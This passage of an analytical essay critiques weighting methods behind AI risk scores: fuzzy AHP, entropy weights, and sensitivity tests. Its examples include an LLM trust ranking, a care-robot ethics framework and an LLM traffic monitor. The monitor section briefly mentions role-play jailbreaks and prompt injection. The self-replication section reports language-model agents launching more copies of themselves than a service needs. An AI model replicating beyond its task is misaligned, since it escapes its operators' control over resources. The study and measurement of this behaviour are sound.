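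The argument against automatic repair is that weights said to come from experts should reflect opinions the experts held. After the repair of AGISE's matrix, the weight of usability depends partly on an opinion that, as far as the record shows, nobody held. Such a correction adds the program designer's judgement about which changes are acceptable to the expert's judgement, which does not make AHP "more objective", as Su, Liu and Zhang (2011) describe it in *Consistency modification of judgment matrix based on genetic algorithm*.

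A repair can also erase useful information. An expert who contradicts herself about usability and failure resolution may be unsure what the two terms mean, and AGISE has no published definition of either. She may also have different situations in mind, such as ordinary use when comparing usability with robustness and an outage when comparing it with failure resolution. Costa acknowledges that some researchers regard circular preferences as natural rather than as errors of judgement. In these cases the assessors should rewrite the question or split the indicator, but they have no reason to look for the problem if a program simply lowers the ratio.

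Another drawback of genetic algorithms is that their random choices can produce different results on different runs. Costa presents this as an advantage because it gives the decision-maker several alternatives. For one three-item matrix, the program produced three solutions, with ratios of 0.092, 0.085 and 0.054. But if nobody asks the expert to choose, the weights depend partly on chance. Developers who use such a program should publish the repaired matrix and the random seed (the number that fixes the program's random choices), or at least check whether repeated runs change the order of the indicators.

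The two approaches work well together if the program only makes suggestions. *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks* (Ishizaka and Siraj, 2020) develops a correction process that keeps the decision-maker involved. For AGISE's matrix, a program could flag the suspect answer and show the expert the four indirect comparisons that disagree with it. She could then reverse the answer, soften it, change one of the others or leave them all unchanged. Readers would learn more from a note of her reasons than from a lower consistency ratio. Researchers have also begun to use language models to suggest corrections.

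If the expert is no longer available, the assessors can calculate the weights from the original matrix and from several small repairs, and report the range. For AGISE's reliability indicators, the weight of usability ranges from 0.23 to 0.31 across the four versions in the earlier table, and that of failure resolution from 0.12 to 0.20. If the AI systems rank in the same order under every version, the contradiction does not matter for a decision based on that ranking. If the order changes, the assessors need another expert, which they could not have learned from a single repaired matrix.

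Some schemes avoid the problem by not asking for comparisons. *Ensuring Consistency in Group Decision Making* (Bilquise and Ibrahim, 2025) reviews 71 studies that use one such method, called Fuzzy Weighted Zero Inconsistency. Each expert rates every criterion separately, typically on a five-point or ten-point scale from unimportant to important, and the method turns the ratings into weights. Six indicators then need 6 ratings instead of 15 comparisons, which substantially reduces the work for large panels. But the method has zero inconsistency because the questionnaire asks for only one rating per indicator, which leaves no second answer to compare it with. It therefore could not have revealed the contradiction between usability and failure resolution.

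## Fuzzy judgements: a ranking of language models and a care robot

Some contradictions in a comparison matrix arise because AHP requires an expert to pick one number when she has a range in mind. She may be sure that jailbreaks matter more than leaks of personal data but unable to say whether they matter 2, 3 or 4 times as much. The assessors can't see this uncertainty in the number she enters. Fuzzy AHP lets her answer in words, such as "moderately more important" or "between medium and high", and converts the words into ranges before calculating the weights.

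The method draws on fuzzy set theory, which Lotfi Zadeh introduced in 1965 to describe categories without sharp boundaries. Van Laarhoven and Pedrycz combined it with AHP in 1983. *Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Alharairi, Amin and colleagues, 2025) reviews 85 articles on the method from 2019 to 2024, in fields from tunnelling to furniture design.

### From a range to a weight

One common version replaces each answer with a triangular number, which has a lowest, a middle and a highest value. "Moderately more important" becomes (2, 3, 4). The value 3 has a membership of 1, which means it belongs fully to this judgement. Membership falls linearly to 0 at 2 and 4, so 2.5 and 3.5 each have a membership of 0.5. The reverse comparison is (1/4, 1/3, 1/2).

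The expert in the first worked example answered 3 for jailbreaks over leaks, 2 for leaks over errors and 5 for jailbreaks over errors. On Alharairi and colleagues' scale, her answers become (2, 3, 4), (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6). Fuzzy AHP then takes the geometric mean of each row three times, once for each position in the triples. The jailbreak row has the products 1 × 2 × 4 = 8, 1 × 3 × 5 = 15 and 1 × 4 × 6 = 24, and their cube roots are 2.00, 2.47 and 2.88. The geometric means of all three rows add up to 3.01, 3.80 and 4.66 for the three positions.

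To get the lowest possible weight, the method divides a row's lowest value by the highest total, which for jailbreaks is 2.00/4.66 = 0.43. The highest weight is 2.88/3.01 = 0.96. The last step, called defuzzification, turns each range back into one number, here by averaging the three values and rescaling the results to sum to one:

| Risk | Lowest | Middle | Highest | Fuzzy AHP weight | Ordinary AHP weight |
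|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.637 | 0.648 |
| Leaks | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.233 | 0.230 |
| Errors | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.129 | 0.122 |

These steps change no weight by more than about 0.01. Chatbot X scores 0.37 and chatbot Y 0.40, so Y still looks riskier.

### What the ranges add

Critics of fuzzy AHP can object that it adds parameters without adding information. The expert in this example still chose one phrase for each pair, just as she would have chosen one number in ordinary AHP. The table added a width of one step on either side, and would have done so even if she had been certain. Tables also differ in the widths they assign. Alharairi and colleagues translate the strongest judgement as (9, 9, 9), which has no width, while the care-robot scheme described below uses (8, 9, 10).

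The arithmetic adds some vagueness to that in the expert's answers. The method gets its highest weight for jailbreaks, 0.96, by dividing the jailbreak row's value of 2.88 by a total that counts the same row as only 2.00, but the row can't have both values at once. Across every combination of answers inside the expert's ranges, the weight of jailbreaks stays between 0.56 and 0.71. The method's range of 0.43 to 0.96 is more than three times as wide.

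Defenders of fuzzy judgements can reply that people often think in ranges, and that asking them for more precision than they have also loses information. Alharairi and colleagues list six studies that compare fuzzy methods with alternatives. Four favour fuzzy AHP for uncertain or ambiguous problems, and the other two conclude that the choice depends on the problem. The review reports these conclusions but no measured errors.

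A better defence is that ranges can show how firm a ranking is, as long as the assessors keep them until the end. Suppose the expert's true answers are 2 for jailbreaks over leaks, 3 for leaks over errors and 4 for jailbreaks over errors, all within the ranges above. The weights are then 0.56, 0.32 and 0.12, and X scores 0.41 against Y's 0.38. Her judgements therefore leave open which chatbot is riskier. Readers could see this from the range of scores, but not from the defuzzified scores of 0.37 for X and 0.40 for Y.

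### Seven experts rank seven language models

*Trustworthiness Evaluation of Large Language Models Using Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (Aksoy, Adem and Dağdeviren, 2025) uses hesitant fuzzy AHP, in which the expert does determine the width of a range. The scale has seven steps, from "no importance" (0) through "medium" (3) to "absolute importance" (6). An expert can choose one step or a phrase that covers several, such as "at least very high importance", which covers 5 and 6.

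They took five criteria from an earlier trust score for machine learning called FRIES: fairness, robustness, integrity, explainability and safety. Integrity means protection against tampering. They count privacy under safety and integrity. FRIES averages the individual scores, which they considered too crude because it ignores the relative importance of the criteria.

Their panel consisted of four men and three women with backgrounds in computer science and statistics, from early-career researchers to senior academics. They worked independently, without a group discussion. For fairness compared with robustness, their answers were:

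| Expert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 2.86 |
| High end | 6 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 5.00 |

The third and seventh experts disagree about the importance of fairness, with ranges of 0 to 3 and 5 to 6 that do not overlap. Averaging the lower and upper ends separately hides this disagreement, though it preserves the experts' average hesitation. The averages suggest a group that places fairness somewhere between medium and very high importance.

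The method then averages each criterion's comparisons with the other four. For fairness, the average is a range from 2.89 to 4.71, with a midpoint of 3.80. Each criterion's weight is its midpoint divided by the sum of all five midpoints. If the reverse comparisons mirror the original ones on the scale from 0 to 6, the midpoints add up to 15 and fairness gets about 25% of the weight, compared with 20% under equal weights. Fairness ranked first among the five criteria and explainability ranked last.

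Because every step is an average, the weights would have been the same if each expert had given only the middle of her range, though the ranges may have made the questions easier to answer. The scale also keeps the weights close together. Under the same assumption about reverse comparisons, a criterion that every expert rated absolutely more important than the other four would get 40% of the total weight. With Saaty's scale, a criterion rated 9 times as important as each of four equal ones gets 9/13, or 69%.

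Aksoy and colleagues say that their method gives more weight to better-informed judgements, but it combines the judgements with an arithmetic mean, which counts all seven experts equally. They also say that the method includes consistency checks, but they report no results from any. They suggest that future studies should measure agreement between the raters.

The same seven experts then rated each model from 1 to 10 on every criterion. The authors averaged the ratings and applied the weights:

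| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.82 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 5.63 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5.38 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5.30 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 4.99 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 4.94 |

GPT-4o leads by 0.95, more than the 0.88 that separates second place from last. Some of the lower places are much closer. At a weight of about 20%, raising one expert's rating by a point adds about 0.03 to a model's score, so two such changes could swap DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large 2, and three could swap Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3.1, which the authors class as open-source, ranks above a proprietary model, although they describe a persistent gap between proprietary and open-source models.

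To test the ranking, the authors ran 11 scenarios. They gave each criterion in turn 99% of the weight, then 90%, and finally weighted all five equally. GPT-4o came first every time. Any set of weights that gives each criterion at least 0.25% is a mixture of the five 99% scenarios, so GPT-4o must lead under all such weights. The experts' comparisons of the criteria were therefore not needed to find the winner, which had practically the best ratings on every criterion.

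The scenarios change only the weights, but the ratings are the weaker part of the study because they are experts' opinions about the models, not results from tests of bias, jailbreaks or errors. GPT-3.5 came second, ahead of several newer models, so the experts may partly have rewarded familiarity. The authors suggest that DeepSeek may have ranked low because it had been in use for only a short time. Newer models have since replaced all seven, so the ranking is no longer a guide to which model to choose.

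### A care robot and a refused dose

*ff4ERA* (2025) applies fuzzy AHP to a decision a machine would make while in use. Researchers at the universities of Bari and L'Aquila designed the framework to score the ethical risks of an AI system's actions. In their example, a robot looking after an elderly or chronically ill patient at home brings her medicine on time, and she refuses it. The robot could try again, alert a caregiver, wait, or accept her decision.

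The designers consider three risks, namely physical harm, violation of the patient's autonomy, and loss of trust. Each gets a score:

risk score = risk level × certainty × weight

The risk level runs from 0 to 100%. Certainty, from 0 to 1, expresses how far the experts believe the inputs and the rules. The weight comes from fuzzy AHP. The published results are:

| Risk | Level | Certainty | Weight | Score |
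|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 78 | 0.632 | 0.573 | 28.25 |
| Loss of trust | 65 | 0.525 | 0.145 | 4.95 |
| Violation of autonomy | 25 | 0.648 | 0.282 | 4.57 |

The score for physical harm is based on the robot's readings, which all run from 1 to 10. The patient's body temperature is 9. Membership in "high" for temperature rises from 0 at a reading of 6 to 1 at a reading of 10, so her temperature is "high" to a degree of (9 − 6)/(10 − 6) = 0.75. The severity of her condition, at 8, is "high" to a degree of 0.60, and her blood pressure, at 7, to a degree of 0.25. Under one rule, physical harm is high if any of these three is high. An "or" rule takes the largest degree, so this one applies with a strength of 0.75.

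The framework cuts off the "high risk" triangle at that height, adds a small contribution that the paper assigns to "medium risk", and takes the centre of the resulting area as the risk level, published as 78. Certainty follows a similar rule. The experts' degrees of belief in the three conditions are 0.62, 0.34 and 0.79, and their confidence in the rule is 0.8, so the certainty is 0.79 × 0.8 = 0.632. The score is then 78 × 0.632 × 0.573 = 28.25.

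Multiplying by certainty oddly raises a risk's score when experts become surer that the risk is low. For autonomy, the certainty that the risk is low is 0.648. If the experts raised that figure to 0.9, the score for violating her autonomy would rise from 4.57 to 6.35. Multiplying by certainty also lowers the scores of serious but poorly understood dangers. A physical harm level of 78 with a certainty of 0.1 would score 4.47, less than either of the other two risks, although uncertainty about a serious harm is usually a reason for more caution.

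The weights contain a calculation error that changes the ranking. The designers assumed a single expert, who rates physical harm over autonomy at (2, 3, 4), physical harm over trust at (4, 5, 6) and autonomy over trust at (2, 3, 4). The middle values in the autonomy row are 1/3, 1 and 3. Their product is 1, so their geometric mean is 1, but the paper gives 1.15. Other values in the autonomy and trust rows are wrong too. The correct weights are 0.630 for physical harm, 0.263 for autonomy and 0.107 for trust. With these weights, autonomy scores 4.26 and trust 3.66, which reverses their order in the ranking.

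A second error affects the consistency check. The paper reports a consistency ratio of 0.69 and calls the judgements inconsistent, but uses them anyway. The correct ratio is about 0.03, well below Saaty's limit.

Physical harm stays far ahead whether or not the errors are corrected, so the example's main conclusion does not change. The errors still matter because the framework is meant to make decisions traceable. The paper prints its intermediate steps, so readers can find and correct the errors.

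### Changing one input at a time

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a result changes when its inputs change. The simplest kind varies one input and holds the others fixed. *ff4ERA* varies each of the four readings used to score physical harm from 1 to 10 in 100 steps. The score rises with temperature and blood pressure, barely changes with the patient's mental state, and first falls and then rises with the severity of her condition.

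That dip is a fault in the robot's reasoning. Recalculated from the published functions and rules, the level of physical harm is about 66% at a severity of 2, 62% at 4 and 82% at 8. The score falls as the patient's condition worsens from 2 to 4 because a rule for "medium risk" starts to apply and lowers the centre of the area. The designers' first criterion was monotonicity, meaning that a small increase in any input should raise the score. They describe the dip as an expected effect of overlapping categories and suggest ways to remove it, but their conclusion still lists monotonicity as confirmed.

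As this case shows, one-at-a-time tests take little effort and can reveal behaviour that nobody intended, but their results depend on the starting point. Temperature already triggers the "or" rule at 0.75 in this example, so a fall in blood pressure changes nothing under the published rules. In a patient with a normal temperature and a mild condition, blood pressure could decide the result.

The designers also tested the weights by adding random noise to the expert's answers 500 times and recalculating. Physical harm ranked first every time. But the noise had a standard deviation of only 0.2, while the expert's own ranges extend a full step in each direction. If she meant 4, 4 and 2, all within her ranges, trust outranks autonomy even with correct arithmetic. The earlier error also appears in this test. Physical harm has a weight of 0.63 to 0.65 in the five samples that the paper prints,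 close to the correct value, but the text reports an average of 0.57.

### What Sobol indices measure

Sobol analysis, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, varies all inputs together and divides the variance of the result among them. The first-order index of an input X for a result Y is:

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

For each value of the weight, such as 0.5, the formula averages the risk score over all possible values of the other inputs. The weight's index is the variance of these averages divided by the total variance of the score. It measures the share of the variance that the weight causes on its own. The total-order index adds the variance that an input causes jointly with others, for example when severity matters only if temperature is low.

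*ff4ERA* reports these indices for the physical harm score, based on 6,144 combinations of inputs:

| Input | Range tested | First-order | Total-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | 0.5–1.0 | 0.255 | 0.278 |
| Weight | 0.4–0.7 | 0.161 | 0.186 |
| Blood pressure | 1–10 | 0.122 | 0.267 |
| Severity | 1–10 | 0.105 | 0.302 |
| Body temperature | 1–10 | 0.104 | 0.262 |
| Mental state | 1–10 | 0.005 | 0.024 |

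The first-order indices add up to 0.75, so about a quarter of the variance comes from inputs acting together. The physical readings interact most, because any of the three can trigger the same rule.

The designers conclude that the weight is the most influential input and that weight and certainty together explain more than 60% of the variance. They take this as validating the framework's structure. But in their own table, certainty has the larger first-order index, the two first-order indices add up to 42%, and the weight ranks fifth of six by total-order index. The paper's text gives different figures, 0.265 for the weight and 0.204 for certainty.

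The formula makes the table's version more plausible than the text's. When a score is a product of independent inputs, each input's first-order index is proportional to its variance divided by the square of its mean. For the weight, which the designers varied evenly between 0.4 and 0.7, this is 0.0075/0.55² = 0.025. For certainty it is 0.0208/0.75² = 0.037, or 1.5 times as large. The ratio in the table is 1.6. In the text the weight has the larger index, which cannot be right for these ranges.

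The same formula shows that an index depends heavily on the range the analyst chooses. With the other inputs unchanged, testing the weight only between 0.53 and 0.61 would reduce its first-order index to about 0.01, and testing it between 0 and 1 would raise it to about two thirds. Neither change would affect how well the framework works for assessing risks to patients.

Even a dominant weight would therefore not validate the design. The designers chose to multiply by the weight, and the analysis confirms that the program does so. The analysis would give the same index if the expert's priorities were absurd, as long as the range stayed the same. If opinions about importance did outweigh a patient's blood pressure and temperature, that could be a reason to worry about the score. The analysis is more useful for finding what the designers call the "weakest links", the inputs that deserve the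 most careful measurement. To validate the scores, the designers would need to compare them with something outside the model, such as nurses' decisions in similar cases or the harm that followed.

### Testing the weights of a self-replication score

A study of AI agents that copy themselves uses a simpler test. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, placed 21 language models in charge of a service on a computer cluster, with ten trials per setting. In the first setting, demand rises and the agent can restore normal service by launching more copies of itself. The question is whether it launches more than it needs. The risk score is:

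risk = replication rate × (α × overuse rate + β × overuse count)

The replication rate is the share of trials in which the agent makes at least one copy. The overuse rate is the share in which it makes too many. The overuse count is the total number of copies over all trials, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. The authors chose 0.5 for both α and β without asking experts or fitting the values to data.

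They then recalculated the scores of five models with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, and of 0.3 and 0.7. In the first setting, the scores were:

| Model | α = 0.5, β = 0.5 | α = 0.4, β = 0.6 | α = 0.3, β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72b | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-32b (thinking) | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| o4-mini | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-8b (thinking) | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.07 |

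The order never changes in the first setting or in the second, where the agent's service is gradually shut down. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the weights have minimal impact on the rankings. But in the first setting, four of these models do either well on both measures or badly on both, so the weights can hardly matter for them.

The authors left GPT-4o out of this test. It overused copies in only 10% of trials but made 38 in total, enough for a converted count of about 1. With equal weights it scores 0.55, below Qwen3-8b's 0.59. With weights of 0.3 for the overuse rate and 0.7 for the converted count, it scores 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.73, above Qwen3-8b's 0.68. The change of weights therefore does alter the ranking once we include GPT-4o. The authors also never tested giving the overuse rate more than half the weight.

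How the count is converted has a larger effect than either weight. The scores in the first setting imply that 20 copies over ten trials become about 0.1 and 27 become almost 1, so an increase of 0.7 copies per trial covers most of the measure's scale. The 66 copies made by Qwen-2.5-72b therefore count hardly more than Qwen3-8b's 27. A test that changes only α and β cannot detect the effect of the conversion.

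### Why a large weight can have little influence

An indicator with a weight of 30% does not necessarily determine 30% of the result. In *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?*, Paolo Paruolo, Michaela Saisana and Andrea Saltelli (2013) measure an indicator's influence by the share of the variance in the composite score that it accounts for across the countries, universities or other items being compared. This share is a first-order Sobol index, but here X is an indicator instead of a weight.

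Weight and influence differ first because some indicators vary more than others. Suppose a score gives two unrelated indicators half the weight each, and their standard deviations across the systems are 0.20 and 0.05. An indicator's contribution to the variance is the square of its weight times its standard deviation:

(0.5 × 0.20)² = 0.0100

(0.5 × 0.05)² = 0.0006

The first indicator accounts for 94% of the variance and the second for 6%. To give them equal influence, the assessors would have to set the weights at 0.2 and 0.8.

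In the trust ranking by Aksoy and colleagues, a criterion's influence depends on how much the models' ratings differ as well as on its weight. The models' average ratings run from 4.29 to 5.29 for explainability and from 5.57 to 8.14 for robustness. If both criteria had a weight of 20%, explainability could separate two models by at most 0.20 points and robustness by at most 0.51. In AGISE, content response management has an overall weight of 7.4%, but both models score 8 on it, so it adds nothing to the difference between their weighted averages.

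The other reason is that indicators can be correlated. If systems that resist jailbreaks also tend to protect personal data, each indicator partly predicts the other, and even one with a weight of zero can appear to account for much of the score. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli examined five composite scores, including the Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that an indicator's declared importance often differed greatly from its measured influence. In many cases, because of the correlations, no set of positive weights could have produced the importance the developers had declared.

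An indicator with little influence on the ranking can still be useful. If every chatbot protects personal data equally well, that indicator will not affect the ranking, but buyers would still want it in the score in case a future model does worse. An indicator's weight expresses how much a given change in it should count, while its influence measures how much it separated the particular systems tested. If assessors publish both, readers can see whether a ranking depends on the risks the experts considered most important.

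However, measuring an indicator's influence requires enough systems. If the relationship between the indicator and the composite score is roughly linear, the measure is their squared correlation. AGISE tested only two models, and any two points lie on a line, so every indicator on which the models differ would have a squared correlation of exactly 1.

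## Weights computed from data instead of expert judgement

Entropy weighting calculates the weights from the indicator readings, without expert judgement. The more the systems differ on an indicator, the more weight it gets. Roszkowska and Wachowicz (2024), in *Impact of Normalization on Entropy-Based Weights in Hellwig’s Method*, describe the method as widely adopted, particularly where people have no prior knowledge of how important each criterion is.

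### How entropy weighting works

Entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced into information theory in 1948, measures here how evenly an indicator's readings are spread over the systems. The assessor first turns each reading into a share of the total for that indicator. If xᵢⱼ is the reading of system i on indicator j, and there are m systems, the share is:

pᵢⱼ = xᵢⱼ/(x₁ⱼ + x₂ⱼ + … + xₘⱼ)

The entropy of the indicator is:

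Eⱼ = −(p₁ⱼ ln p₁ⱼ + … + pₘⱼ ln pₘⱼ)/ln m

It is 1 if every system has the same reading and 0 if only one system has a reading above zero. (A share of zero adds nothing to the sum.) The weight is the indicator's distance from perfect evenness, divided by the total of these distances over all n indicators:

wⱼ = (1 − Eⱼ)/[(1 − E₁) + … + (1 − Eₙ)]

Take three invented models and two dangers:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Entropy | Weight |
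|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First danger | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Second danger | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.73 | 1 |

The first danger gets no weight because all three models have the same reading for it. It would still get no weight if every reading were 1.0 and the danger were help with making a weapon. Model A looks safe because its composite score is 0.1.

The zero weight cannot change the order of these three models, but people also use risk scores to decide whether a model is safe enough to release, and for that decision a grave danger common to all three may be the most important fact. *Entropy and Normalization in MCDA* (Roszkowska, 2026) draws the same distinction between how well a criterion separates the options, which entropy measures, and how important the criterion is.

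The rule can also exaggerate a small danger. Suppose the readings for the first danger are 0, 0 and 0.01. Its entropy is now 0, the lowest possible value, and it gets 79% of the weight, even though two models never show it and the third hardly does. Zeros like these are likely in tests for rare failures. Zhu, Tian and Yan (2020) found in *Effectiveness of Entropy Weight Method in Decision-Making* that too many zeros distort the results, and they call the method's rationality questionable.

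For the chatbots X and Y from the first worked example, entropy weighting gives jailbreaks a weight of 0.30, leaks 0.52 and errors 0.18. Leaks get the largest weight because X's leak reading is 3.5 times Y's. With these weights, X scores 0.53 and Y scores 0.31, so X looks riskier, whereas the expert's weights made Y look riskier.

### Rescaling the readings changes the weights

Many users of the method first rescale each indicator so that its lowest reading becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. With only two systems, every indicator on which they differ then has one 0 and one 1. The entropy of each such indicator is 0, so they all get equal weights, however large or small the original differences were. If all systems have the same reading on an indicator, the rescaling formula divides zero by zero.

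Rescaling can change the weights a lot. In the three-model example, if model C improves from 0.5 to 0.4 on the first danger, that danger gets 1.7% of the weight without rescaling and 37% with it, because rescaling stretches a difference of 0.1 over the whole scale.

Mukhametzyanov (2021), in *Specific character of objective methods for determining weights of criteria in MCDM*, found similar jumps in a table of eight options and five criteria. One criterion's weight was 0.612 with the original data, 0.223 after the usual rescaling and 0.081 after a variant of that rescaling. He reports that changing a single entry from 85 to 72 raised a different criterion's weight from 0.146 to 0.231. Recalculating from his printed table gives about 0.196, which is still an increase of about a third. He concludes that people can manipulate the weights by manipulating how the data are transformed.

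Different weights can still produce nearly the same ranking. Roszkowska and Wachowicz compared EU countries on five education indicators and obtained two quite different sets of entropy weights, one with rescaling and one without. The choice between them had only a very weak effect on the final ranking.

### A risk monitor for language models

*Risk Assessment and Security Analysis of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and Li, 2025) uses entropy weighting in a system that monitors a deployed language model's traffic for signs of an attack and changes its defences as the risk rises. The system assesses a single service rather than comparing models.

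Some of its indicators describe the text, such as sensitive words per thousand, biased associations between words, and the share of abusive requests. Others measure behaviour over time, including a real-time risk level and the share of unusual API calls (requests that other software sends to the model). For example, opening medical records more than five times a minute counts as unusual.

The paper gives entropy weights for only two of these indicators and combines them as follows:

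risk = 0.409 × sensitive words + 0.591 × unusual API calls

The authors do not publish the readings needed to recalculate the two weights, or say whether each observation is a user, a request or a period of time. If each observation is an hour, a steady stream of attacks would give an indicator high entropy and a small weight, while a single burst would give it a large one. The text describes rescaling by the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the readings), but the printed formula uses the lowest and highest readings.

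A four-level matrix links the risk score and the share of unusual calls to a response:

| Level | Score | Unusual calls | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Below 0.35 | Below 10% | Regular monitoring |
| Medium | 0.35 to 0.60 | 10% to 15% | Masking data |
| High | 0.60 to 0.75 | 15% to 20% | Returning to an earlier model |
| Critical | 0.75 or more | 20% or more | Blocking in real time |

The choice of weights can change the risk level. If the rescaled readings are 0.2 for sensitive words and 0.95 for unusual calls, the score is 0.64, which is high. Equal weights would give 0.575, which is medium.

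For the experiments, the authors combined public datasets, attacks written by GPT-4 and anonymised industry data. They compared their dynamic assessment with a static one on attacks that use role play to get around a model's rules. The response time fell from 210 to 50 milliseconds and the false-positive rate from 8.7% to 4.5%. In separate tests of the defences, the share of jailbreak attempts intercepted rose from 37% to 89%.

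None of these results tests the entropy weights. Multiplying by 0.409 takes no less time than multiplying by 0.5, so the faster response must come from other parts of the system. The weights may have helped reduce false positives, but the authors did not run the same system with equal or expert weights to check. The paper is also inconsistent about a rival system called GUARDIAN, whose false-positive rate is 8.2% in the experiments and 16.5% in the conclusion.

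### What "objective" means

Zhang, Lyu and Li write that entropy weighting eliminates the bias of subjective judgement, but they set several weights in their own system by hand. In calculating the share of abusive requests, they weight prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input) at 0.6 and jailbreaks at 0.4. For the impact of an attack, they weight leaked data at 0.5, bias at 0.3 and availability at 0.2. They do not explain these choices, which affect the risk level as much as the entropy weights do.

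Entropy weights can still more reasonably be called objective than AGISE's weights, which start from experts' opinions. Anyone who applies the same formula to the same readings will get the same weights, and no expert can adjust them to favour a product. But people choose the indicators, the systems to compare and the rescaling method. They also choose the rule that a larger difference deserves a larger weight, which is a judgement about importance. Mukhametzyanov calls it "erroneous" to think that weights are objective because computing them is a technical matter.

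A developer could influence its own score without changing the formula by adding a very bad model to the comparison. This would raise the weight of the indicators on which that model differs most from the other models, and lower the weight of the remaining indicators.

### Working back from a ranking

Another way to avoid asking experts for weights is to have them rank whole systems, then try to find weights that reproduce the ranking. Decision analysts call this preference disaggregation. According to *Best-Worst Disaggregation* (2024), it is useful when experts know some of the options well and find it easier to judge them as a whole than to compare criteria. For example, a security tester may be confident that one chatbot is more dangerous than another without being able to say how many times more important jailbreaks are than leaks.

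A genetic algorithm can search for weights that reproduce an expert's ranking of systems. Each candidate is a list of weights, and its fitness is the number of pairs of systems that its composite scores put in the expert's order. *An evolutionary approach to preference disaggregation in a MURAME-based credit scoring problem* (Corazza, Funari and Gusso, 2012) uses a related method, particle swarm search, to find the settings of a credit-scoring model that agree best with a set of past decisions. A plain weighted sum doesn't need such a search, because each pair in the ranking gives a linear inequality, and linear programming can find weights that satisfy them all or prove that none exist.

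Suppose an expert says only that Y is riskier than X. On the readings in the first worked example, this requires:

0.3 × w₁ > 0.5 × w₂ + 0.3 × w₃

where w₁ is the weight of jailbreaks, w₂ of leaks and w₃ of errors. Since the weights sum to one, this is the same as w₁ > 0.5 + w₂/3. About 19% of all possible weightings satisfy it, including the AHP weights of 0.65, 0.23 and 0.12, but also 0.55, 0.10 and 0.35.

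Ranking more systems narrows the choice of weights only if the new comparisons rule some weights out. The chatbot Z from the rank-reversal example has the same readings as Y for leaks and errors and a worse one for jailbreaks. Every set of positive weights puts Z above Y, so adding Z to the top of the ranking doesn't rule out any of them.

Sets of weights that fit the expert's ranking can still rank a new system differently. Chatbot V, for example, has readings of 0.3 for jailbreaks, 0.2 for leaks and 0.9 for errors. With the AHP weights, V scores 0.35 and Y 0.41, but with weights of 0.55, 0.10 and 0.35, V scores 0.50 and Y 0.40. Both sets fit the expert's ranking perfectly, so the ranking gives no reason to prefer either. *Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) describes two ways to proceed. An analyst can pick one representative set of weights,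 or use all the compatible sets and check whether the conclusion holds under each. The second is safer for risk scores because it shows which conclusions the ranking does not support.

An error in the ranking carries over into the weights. The expert may have ranked Y above X because the press covered Y's jailbreaks heavily, even though X does more harm. The search will still return a jailbreak weight above one half and fit the ranking perfectly. It can reveal a mistake only if no weights reproduce the ranking, as when an expert ranks Y above Z.

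### From an order of importance to half a million weightings

In *An AI for Robust MCDM Ranking in a Large Number of Criteria*, Garcia-Gastelum, Uzeta-Obregon and colleagues (2025) use a genetic algorithm to infer weights. The decision-maker only has to rank the criteria by importance, without ranking the options or stating any ratios. They tested this on the 2016 competitiveness index of the Mexican Institute for Competitiveness (IMCO), which scores Mexico's 32 states on 100 criteria. AHP would need 4,950 pairwise comparisons to weight 100 criteria in a single matrix.

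Each candidate is a list of 100 weights. Its fitness is how many of four conditions it meets: the weights sum to one, none is negative, none is larger than all the others combined, and they follow IMCO's order of importance. With 1,000 candidates in each of 1,100 generations, the program found 562,634 sets of weights that met all four.

When the states were ranked with each of these sets, Mexico City came first every time. A final ranking, based on the average of the sets, agrees closely with IMCO's published ranking at the top and bottom but differs in the middle, by five places for Yucatán and four each for Baja California Sur and Nayarit.

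The authors take the agreement on first and second place as a sign that they inferred the weights correctly. But IMCO supplied both the order of importance and the published ranking, so the agreement is not independent evidence. If IMCO is wrong about what makes a state competitive, both rankings are likely to share the error. The authors also never varied the order of importance, so their test shows only that Mexico City's lead does not depend on the exact weights when that order is fixed.

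A genetic algorithm is not needed for this task either. A program can draw 100 random positive numbers, divide them by their sum and assign the largest to the most important criterion, the next largest to the second, and so on. Nearly every draw will meet all four conditions. If the draws cover the possible weightings evenly, their average follows a simple formula called the rank order centroid, one of the classical methods that *Surrogate Weight Research* reviews. For n criteria, the weight of the one in place k is:

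wₖ = (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n)/n

For three criteria this gives 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11, which is close to the AHP weights in the first worked example, even though the expert only ranked jailbreaks as more important than leaks and leaks as more important than errors. Y scores 0.39 and X scores 0.38, but they are nearly tied, because 48% of all the weightings that follow her order make Y riskier and 52% make X riskier. A buyer would learn more from these percentages than from the two scores.

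The seemingly technical condition that no weight may exceed the others combined can also decide the ranking. It hardly ever has an effect with 100 criteria, but with three it caps the weight of jailbreaks at 0.5. Y can then never be riskier than X, whatever weights the search finds.

### Keeping AHP but measuring the options

Some schemes use experts to set the weights and data to measure the indicators. In *A Quantitative Data Risk Assessment Model Based on Improved AHP*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe one they developed at the Beijing Institute of Technology to assess the privacy risk of datasets. They considered ordinary AHP too subjective and too slow for large, changing streams of data.

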